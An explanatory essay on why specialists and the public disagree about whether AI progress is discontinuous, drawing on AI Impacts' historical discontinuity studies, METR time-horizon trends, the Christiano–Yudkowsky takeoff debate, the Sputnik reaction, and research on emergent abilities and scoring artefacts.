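# Why experts and the public disagree about whether AI progress is discontinuous

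## What counts as a jump, and to whom

Frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time, have improved for years on a wide range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Many specialists who follow those scores describe a trend with some changes of pace, but many people outside the field, who may be talking about the same model in the same week, describe a series of sudden arrivals: nothing much, then a chatbot that writes essays, then a program that does a day's coding unattended.

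The difference matters in practice because someone who can read a trend can prepare for what comes next. But specialists can still be wrong, since progress has often surprised them too and some breaks in the trend are real. Telling real breaks from apparent ones requires a definition of a jump that does not depend on how anyone feels about it.

### Sizing a discontinuity

Every technology advances in steps, since engineers build one machine and then another, so the existence of a step means little. Its size against earlier progress means more. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, built its definition on that comparison. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work), a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some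 measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. The unit is years of past progress:

discontinuity in years = (observed value − expected value) ÷ past progress per year

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new invention raises it to 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

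When a quantity grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms, because equal percentage gains are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the 600 units had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which at that level is also two units. The same leap to 800 then comes to about 81 years, because we have assumed a different pattern of past growth.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate above ten years of progress and large above a hundred, and "robust" only if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend. The expected value includes the years since the last data point, so a century of standstill followed by a century's worth of progress in one day scores zero. The group treats first appearances separately, because the first scooter of a given brand represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such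 scooters. It normally does not attempt the calculation with fewer than two earlier data points, because there is no trend to depart from. Many people who met a modern chatbot for the first time also had too few earlier data points to form a trend.

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity is also hard to meet in a fast-moving field. If a quantity doubles every six months, an advance one year ahead of trend is four times the extrapolated value, and an advance ten years ahead is about a million times the extrapolated value. The group illustrates its definition with a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a little over five years of progress, which falls short of the threshold. A specialist who reports "no discontinuity" by that standard and a user who reports an enormous improvement may not disagree about any facts.

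### Level, rate and the choice of past

A jump in level raises a curve once without changing its slope, while a change of rate alters only the slope from then on. The two are easy to confuse when data are sparse. Suppose a quantity that rose by two units a year starts rising by six. If it is measured annually, the first new point is two years ahead of the old trend, which looks like noise. If the next measurement comes only after five years, the point is ten years ahead, and the change of rate looks like a borderline moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts uses judgment to separate the two. It keeps the old trend after one surprising point and generally starts a new one after two in a row.

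Recent AI progress seems to include both a jump in level and a faster rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability to see which best predicted data held back from the fit. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI estimates a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The fourth measure, drawn from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a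 break.

The choice of measure can determine whether an advance counts as a jump, and older technologies show this more clearly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but finds no clear advance in explosive power per dollar.

The past period one extrapolates from matters as much. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually one half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. A model released one year after the last record, with a time horizon ten times as long, would be nine months ahead of the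 2019 trend, ten weeks ahead of the 2023 trend, and ten weeks behind the 2024 trend.

The same data can support both views. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart. The line looks nearly straight, which would mean steady exponential growth. Split by year, however, the same figures show growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Todd attributes the rise to Anthropic's increasing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate can rise as Anthropic's share does, even if neither company's own growth rate changes.

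### Capability, usefulness and surprise

People who argue over whether AI "jumped" are often answering different questions. One is whether a measured capability rose above its trend, another is whether the technology suddenly became more useful to somebody, and a third is whether the advance exceeded what a particular observer expected. These questions frequently have different answers for the same advance.

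In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was just enough for a gold medal. Much of the audience saw this as a leap. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result, though new, was little evidence of progress in capability, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the remaining one was far harder than anything an AI system had solved.

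Usefulness can also jump because of a threshold effect, in which a smoothly changing quantity passes a critical value and the outcome changes suddenly. An assistant that gets one task in five wrong saves little time, because its user must check everything. If it gets only one in a hundred wrong, the user may stop checking and hand over the whole job. So even if the error rate falls steadily, the user's working day can change within a week.

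Something like this may have happened to the programmer Andrej Karpathy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 he dismissed AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) as slop that would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote, "I’ve never felt this much behind as a programmer." On the fastest of METR's fitted trends, the time horizon grows by about 60 percent in two months, but his opinion changed by much more than that. A threshold would explain the larger change, but so would an unusually large improvement in those tools, and we can't tell from this anecdote which explanation is right.

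Surprise depends on the forecast as well as the event. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that started from a model able to complete about half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours. The long-run trend implied that this task length would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster, who knew the data well, was unsure whether the trend had recently steepened and so raised the median guess to 24 hours, but even that proved too low.

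### How often the observer looks

If a quantity doubles steadily every six months, someone who checks it monthly sees it rise by about 12 percent each time, while someone who checks every two years sees it multiply by sixteen. The formula above gives a discontinuity of zero in both cases, provided the trend is correctly read as exponential.

A smooth curve can look discontinuous if observers extrapolate in a straight line, expecting the next interval to add as much as the last one did. The observer who checks every two years has seen values of 1 and then 16, a gain of 7.5 a year, and so expects 31 next time. The reading is 256. The excess of 225, at 7.5 a year, is 30 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. The monthly observer who makes the same mistake is wrong by less than four days' progress each month and will hardly notice. Frequent observers therefore make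 smaller errors, even though they understand growth no better.

Observers of AI differ a great deal in this respect, and the evidence on them comes from several groups:

- **Laboratory insiders** work at the companies that build frontier models and can see results before release.
- **Academic and other outside researchers** know the methods and the literature but mostly test what the companies publish.
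- **Superforecasters** have a record of accurate predictions and need not know the field.
- **Heavy users** work with AI daily, whatever their profession.
- **The public**, in most surveys, means people with no professional knowledge of AI. Some of them use it constantly and some have never tried it.

The groups overlap. A translator who uses a model eight hours a day may know its current abilities better than a computer science professor who last tried one months ago, but may know nothing about the trend that led to those abilities.

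The word "expert" can also refer to different groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which uses monthly surveys to compare experts, superforecasters and the general public, recruits the prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. This suits its purpose, but it produces a different sample than one drawn from conference author lists or company staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year study, and the panel's early results show experts disagreeing widely about the speed of change.

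### The specialists' own quarrel

The best-known version of that disagreement concerns "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff will be gradual. He reasons that a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build than the invention itself, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, so people should see large effects before overwhelming ones. As a test, he predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even a gradual takeoff would be an upheaval.

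Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejects the inference from gradual technology to gradual impact. In a published exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he granted that precursors always exist but wrote that the "real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not machines that flew 80 percent slower. He argued that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains built much like human ones but no space programme at all.

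Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was never selecting for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. Companies do select for usefulness, he argues, so they would have found such a change early. Yudkowsky replies that human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals but turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering, which suggests that a small design change can open up many abilities at once. Their main disagreement is whether AI developers will find such a change before less capable systems have spread through the economy. Neither is certain the other is wrong. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

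Alexander's essay also uses a thought experiment to attribute part of the dispute to measurement. In it, an AI's effective IQ triples every year from a tiny starting value. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a benchmark paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 makes society unrecognisable. The growth rate is the same in both years, but only someone who already knew which quantity to plot could see that. Yudkowsky goes further and expects breaks in the underlying ability as well.

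Several writers complain that the vocabulary adds to the confusion. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA separates continuity, meaning smooth and predictable improvement, from speed, so a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one can contain surprises. But smooth progress isn't always predictable. An S-shaped curve is continuous but notoriously hard to extrapolate before it bends, while a staircase with even steps is discontinuous but easy to extrapolate. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, yet it could look much like one to the people living through it. The economic test can also mislead. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI remains a small part of the economy until it is nearly transformative, steady technical progress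 will produce a sudden break in output.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The model it discusses, by researcher Tom Davidson, belongs to the "slow" school. In it, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Someone who checked every two years would see AI's abilities only once or twice during that rise.

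## Past technologies: measured jumps and public shocks

Yudkowsky and Christiano both argue from older inventions, such as the nuclear reactor and the aeroplane, so it helps to know how often progress in older technologies jumped. AI Impacts collected historical data on 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis, and looked for discontinuities. The main researchers, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, found that 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one large and robust jump, meaning a clear break from trend equal to over a century of earlier progress.

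### How the researchers looked for jumps

AI Impacts looked for examples of discontinuous progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It ended up with about ninety suggestions, many of which nobody has yet followed up. For each area it pursued, the group needed a measure with usable historical data, and it often chose the measure based on what data existed. It skipped measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

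At each data point, a researcher judged what the trend had been up to then. The researchers usually chose between a straight line and an exponential curve, and leaned towards the exponential in doubtful cases. They calculated the rate of progress from the first and last points of whatever period seemed relevant.

The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more this way, but judged only 20 of them robust. One of the others was Christopher Columbus's second Atlantic crossing, in 1493, which averaged 5.8 knots. That was much faster than his first crossing and nominally 1,465 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts suspects that the reasons were ordinary variation between voyages, a more experienced crew, and that Columbus was aiming for the Americas the second time.

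Fourteen of the 88 jumps were both large and robust. They came from ten events, some of which broke more than one record:

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
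| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | nuclear weapons | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
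| 1957 | intercontinental missile | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | a ceramic superconductor | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The 32 percent figure is best read as a loose upper bound, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately looked at 50 technologies, counted 12 with a big discontinuity, and assumed that a third of those would hold up under closer study. That comes to 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which its author thought might still be too high.

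The choice of curve can also create or remove a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the largest Royal Navy ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a definite date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

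The telegraph result depends on the length of the message. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, by which the cable was over two thousand years ahead of the previous trend.

Of the sixteen trends that tracked a desirable feature other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, eleven contained a large jump. None of the six trends that tracked something close to the product's main purpose did. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother where many people are working on the thing being measured, though six trends are not many. Neither of the collection's two AI trends contained a jump ten years ahead of trend. One tracked chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and the other tracked image recognition, where the 2012 success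 of the neural network AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier contest results.

A jump may also be a sign that faster progress is coming. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the records then rose by 129 miles an hour each year instead of 16. But the count of 14 came from a quick look at the data, and faster progress didn't follow every jump. For example, nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

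### The Atlantic crossing of 1919

Transatlantic flight produced a large measured jump through a threshold effect. Regular steamship services across the Atlantic began in the late 1830s, and crossings at first took more than ten days. By the 1870s they took about six, according to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, so historians have a dense series of speed records. The record rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 knots (30 miles an hour) by 1909.

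The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer could fly at about 30 miles an hour, but only for hundreds of feet, and the shortest Atlantic crossing is about 1,600 miles. With enough range, it would have beaten the ships' crossing record by about six years of progress, too little to count as a discontinuity. Instead, aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record.

In June 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts gives their average speed as 106 knots, four times that of the fastest liners, and says the gain in speed equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

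The record behaved this way because it depended on two quantities:

- While aircraft range is less than the width of the ocean, record speed = speed of the fastest ship.
- Once aircraft range is at least the width of the ocean, record speed = speed of the fastest ship or the fastest such aircraft, whichever is greater.

The record therefore jumps when aircraft can first fly far enough to cross the ocean, and the size of the jump depends on how much faster than ships they have become by then. The First World War may have made the jump larger, because the *Daily Mail* suspended its large cash prize for the crossing during the war while military aircraft kept improving.

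In 1918, someone who followed liners could not have seen the jump coming, even with decades of good data, because records of ships don't show how far an aeroplane can fly. They could have estimated from a chart of aircraft range when aircraft would reach 1,600 miles, and then looked up how fast aircraft were likely to be by that date. The estimate might have been years out, but it would have shown that the crossing record was about to rise steeply. People in aviation did expect the flight, and several crews were preparing for it when the war ended. The flight did not stand out in the aircraft data. AI Impacts finds only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, made by the Fairey Delta 2.

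The change came much later for travellers. Air & Space's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* says that flying boats carried only a few rich and important people across the ocean before airliners began to replace these aircraft in 1945. Air travel across the ocean reached 312,000 passengers a year by 1950. Although the crossing record jumped in 1919, aircraft performance rose gradually, and ordinary passengers had little reason to notice until about 1950.

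### The missile that had to be fast

Until 1957, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted aircraft. That year the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) puts its speed at roughly 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of trend. The flight time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

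A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so the distance it must cover determines how fast it has to go. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the most efficient angle of launch is 45 degrees, at which the missile climbs as fast as it moves forward. If its horizontal speed is v and gravity is g, it stays up for 2v ÷ g seconds and travels 2v² ÷ g. Turned around, this gives:

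horizontal speed = √(g × distance ÷ 2)

A ballistic missile has to fly at about 6,900 knots to cover 1,600 miles. In 1945 a Lockheed Constellation airliner had crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. A much slower missile would have fallen short, so the first one able to make the crossing was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin unless aircraft had become enormously faster in the meantime. AI Impacts is unsure of the R-7's exact speed, but this hardly affects the result. For the jump to equal less than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, the missile would have had to fly at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

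Someone who followed rockets could therefore have made a better forecast than the person who followed aircraft in 1918. Rocket range was rising, and simple physics gave the minimum speed a missile needed to cross the ocean, so only the date was uncertain.

### When a technology enters a new market

The management scholar Daniel Levinthal gave a general account of such cases in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), borrowing the idea of speciation from evolutionary biology. When a few animals become separated from their population, their genes hardly differ from those of the animals they left behind. But they live under new conditions, and over many generations they may evolve into something quite different. Levinthal argued that much the same happens when people first apply an existing technology to a new use. The device may barely change at that moment, but its new users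 want different things from it and may have far more money to spend, so development can change direction and speed up.

Wireless communication is his main example. In the 1880s the physicist Heinrich Hertz built laboratory apparatus to produce and detect electromagnetic waves. Others adapted similar equipment for telegraphy, where distance mattered most. Voice transmission required a clearer and steadier signal, and broadcasting required receivers that households could afford. People who knew only the older telegraph or entertainment businesses could have seen wireless as a sudden arrival from outside, while an engineer who had followed the equipment would have recognised most of its parts.

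Levinthal's account explains how observers in an established market can miss a technology that has been developing elsewhere. It only partly fits the 1919 flight, because fast commercial growth on the Atlantic route took another quarter of a century. It also does not rule out inventions in which the underlying technology does jump.

### Measured size and fame

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of such an invention. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* tested other ways of drawing the earlier trend, and the jump still equaled more than three thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the enormous gap between the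 energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. People often attribute it instead to the chain reaction, which has a threshold because it needs a critical mass of material.

Explosive power per dollar did not jump. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 around 1920. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the expense of making one more bomb, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough, and it understates the cost of a conventional bomb because the TNT price covers only the explosive.

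The record temperature for superconductors jumped in 1987, but few people outside physics follow that measure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Between 1911 and 1986 researchers raised the record from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to a little under 30, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out going much further. In 1986 a new ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and the next year a related one reached 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier pace at 0.41 kelvin a year, so the 58-kelvin jump equals about 140 years of progress at that pace. The pace afterwards was 5.7 kelvin a year. Specialists had the most reason to be surprised, because their theory had given them a specific, mistaken expectation.

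Penicillin is famous, but its effect on syphilis, the only disease AI Impacts checked, was not a measurable jump. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (AI Impacts, 2020) found that the sharpest drop in American syphilis deaths was equal to about five years of progress and came around 1940. In June 1942 the United States still had only enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten patients. The earlier treatment, arsenic and bismuth, also worked well, with reported cure rates above 90 percent among patients who completed it. But it was toxic and took about a year, and perhaps only a quarter of patients got a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients could finish the treatment.

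Penicillin hardly changed the chance of a cure for syphilis patients who completed treatment, but it made patients about four times as likely to complete it. AI Impacts still doubts that this was a large discontinuity, because as recently as 1910 the arsenic drug had been an enormous advance over mercury, which often poisoned patients over years. This comparison doesn't show how far penicillin departed from trend for other infections, such as blood poisoning, which had different earlier treatments.

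Many accounts credit Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seeds, with creating the cotton economy of the American South and so entrenching slavery. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day. Two earlier and much less famous machines, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but the records are so poor that these jumps may just reflect missing data. American cotton production was already growing quickly before 1793 and continued on much the same path afterwards.

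Some evidence does suggest that Whitney's gin was a discontinuity. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, and the design could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but hard to clean. But it damaged the fibre, and some planters were still using the older foot-powered gins in the 1860s. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book supplied much of the data, argues that the history of the gin was one of continuity. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South* remarks that historians regularly credit the machine with starting the cotton boom, yet very few have seriously studied it. Its fame may owe more to what happened to cotton and slavery afterwards than to its advantages over other gins.

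### Sputnik

For Sputnik, there is direct evidence of what the public thought at the time. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, a 22-inch aluminium sphere that weighed about 180 pounds and transmitted a radio beep. The altitude jumps that AI Impacts identified include some pellets that scientists shot into space the same year, which were 35 years ahead of trend, but not Sputnik. However, Sputnik's rocket was a version of the R-7, the missile that produced the 500-year jump in weapon speed.

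The Soviet government had said before Sputnik that it would launch a satellite. In July 1955 the White House announced plans to launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958, and the Soviet Union soon announced the same plan. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences promised a launch within a few months in a June 1957 newspaper article. That month a Soviet radio magazine printed the satellites' transmission frequencies. These statements gave no launch date, and Western scientists complained that the official Soviet plans were vague. Even so, a historian quoted in American Heritage called Sputnik "an astonishing development only for the uninformed", a group that included much of Congress and the press.

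American intelligence analysts had expected a Soviet satellite. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017) shows from declassified documents that in December 1955 they officially estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In January 1956 the CIA's scientific office thought that an all-out effort could succeed by late 1956 or early 1957, which proved too early. In March 1957 another estimate judged the Soviet Union capable of a launch before the end of that year. The paper appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an obvious interest in showing that it was not caught out, but the dated estimates support the paper's account. Ryan and Keeley also point out that the analysts knew a launch was coming but not on which day.

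The National Security Council had foreseen the political effect, noting in 1955 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. President Eisenhower knew this but still put the American satellite's scientific value ahead of launching it quickly. After the Soviet launch, he told reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and many people concluded that he was out of touch.

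Press coverage of Sputnik's launch varied more than popular accounts suggest. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from International Affairs Seminars of Washington, summarises a talk by Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist who had gathered the surveys of the time. Michael noted that the *New York Times* gave the launch an unusual three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three. An NBC radio announcer introduced the satellite's beep as "the sound that forevermore separates the old from the new," according to Dickson's *A Blow to the Nation*.

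*One Small Ball in the Air* describes a furore that built over several days, as politicians and commentators worked out what the satellite might mean for national security. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said it proved that the Soviet Union had "the ultimate weapon". But the R-7 was so slow to prepare and so vulnerable to attack that the Soviet military only deployed four as missiles. Some people who knew the subject were alarmed too. The editor of *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine, wrote a series of scathing editorials about American policy.

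The polls that Michael collected show a much calmer public:

- Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite.
- In a Baltimore survey, 60 percent had heard of satellites but only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what they were. These figures hardly moved after the launch, despite the flood of coverage.
- Gallup found that only about half of people were surprised.
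- In another Gallup sample, from Washington and Chicago, half saw the launch as a blow to American prestige, and 60 percent expected the United States to make the next great advance.
- In a poll by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level.

The finding on surprise seems odd at first, since many of the people Gallup asked had not known about the satellite beforehand. Perhaps someone who has never thought about satellites has no expectations for Sputnik to contradict, and may treat it as more news about rockets and bombs. Ignorance of a trend can make an advance look unimportant as well as sudden.

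The public was calm, but it did not understand the situation well. In a Minnesota poll, 65 percent of respondents thought the United States could put up a satellite within 30 days, as did 56 percent of those with a college education. The first American satellite went up almost four months after Sputnik.

Other accounts describe real alarm. Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked, and a history published by NASA cites a United States Information Agency analysis, made within two weeks of the launch, that referred to near-hysteria in the country. That analysis was informal, whereas Michael drew on several surveys. But some of the survey samples came from single cities or states, and a question about national prestige may miss private fear. The journalist and pollster Samuel Lubell thought that people in New Jersey were more worried than they admitted. Still, the surveys make a general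 panic hard to believe, and Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it occurred in Washington.

He argued that officials judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage and by what commentators were saying. Both officials and commentators greatly overestimated how agitated ordinary people were, and officials added to the confusion by speaking and acting on that assumption.

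## What AI test scores show

AI Impacts' collection included only two trends in AI. Researchers have since tested language models on a much wider range of abilities. Scores on some individual abilities stay near zero across several model sizes, then rise sharply in larger models. Measures that combine many tests have risen fairly steadily, though faster recently.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

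Language models usually improve smoothly and predictably as they are made larger and trained with more data and computing power. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to apparent exceptions, which they called emergent abilities. These are abilities that smaller models lack and that appear, seemingly suddenly, in larger ones. If abilities really arrive this way, tests on small models are of little use for predicting what the next large one will do.

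Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score barely changes, and then the score can rise sharply.

Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must be right, and a mistake is equally likely at each one. Then:

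chance of completing the task = (accuracy per step)²⁰

The table compares this task with a shorter and a longer one.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | 5-step task completed | 20-step task completed | 100-step task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% | 1% | almost never |
| 90% | 2 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 1 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

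A researcher who counted mistakes would see them fall steadily from the start, while one who counted completed 20-step tasks would see almost none until accuracy per step passed 80 percent, and then a steep rise. For the 100-step task, the rise would start even later.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 80 percent of steps right, given 50 of these 20-step tasks, has a 56 percent chance of completing none of them and scoring zero. Real tasks don't fit this calculation exactly, because a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and an early mistake can ruin all the later steps.

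### Jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, agree that scores on most benchmarks rise smoothly with model size and that finer scoring smooths out many of the exceptions, but a few abilities still appear abruptly. They looked for the reason in the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. Because training is expensive, a published curve usually shows only one run at each size.

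Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40, so a model had to learn a method that worked on longer numbers than it had seen. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a jump. On a similar counting task, performance leapt suddenly with one seed and rose in an almost straight line with another, even though both used the same data and settings.

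Zhao and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two clusters. They switched to a continuous measure of error, based on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer, and the clusters remained.

They found something similar in two small versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. They reset the final layers and retrained each model 80 times on each mix of data, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the training data, most copies of the smaller model scored about zero because they had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. At 10 percent, some copies stayed near zero and others reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, every copy scored around the guessing level or better. The jump came mainly from learning the exam's format, so a rise from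 zero to 25 percent would be little evidence of the model's knowledge.

These experiments support part of each side's case. A model may have an ability that a slightly smaller one lacks, even though the chance of acquiring that ability changes smoothly with size. The experiments also found one true threshold, in the addition task, where successful models suddenly appeared at three layers, although most three-layer models still failed. However, the evidence comes from small or partly retrained models, and nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to see whether it behaves the same way. If it does, laboratory insiders who watch many training runs could see an ability becoming gradually more likely, while the public sees only the model that the company releases.

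### When an artefact of scoring is a real jump

Even when all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump, the jump can be real for a user who needs the whole task done. Suppose the 20 steps produce a computer program. Someone who can't read code has no use for a program with only 18 correct steps. At 90 percent accuracy per step, this person gets a working program about one time in eight, and at 99 percent, about four times in five. A programmer who can find and fix the mistakes sees a more gradual change, from an average of two fixes per program to an average of one fix for every five programs.

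The programmer and the other user have watched the same improvement, but the programmer can sensibly measure it by the number of remaining mistakes, and the other user by the all-or-nothing score. This threshold effect gives people without professional skills a good reason to report a sudden change where a professional reports a steady one.

### How the two main scales work

To judge overall progress, researchers need a scale that covers both weak early models and strong recent ones. Most benchmarks can't do this, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly.

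METR's time horizon deals with the problem by using tasks of very different lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built version 1.1 of the measure:

1. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with instructions and an automatic scorer.
2. Software engineers attempted the tasks, typically about four to a task, and METR took an average of the times of those who succeeded. For 29 percent of tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
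3. Each AI model attempted each task several times.
4. METR fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.

With p as the chance of success, the curve is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

The left side is zero when p is one half, so the model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which log₂(human time) equals a ÷ b. GPT-4's was about four minutes. The calculation uses neither the time the AI takes nor the model's release date. METR therefore did not build exponential growth into the method, and could have found slower growth or none.

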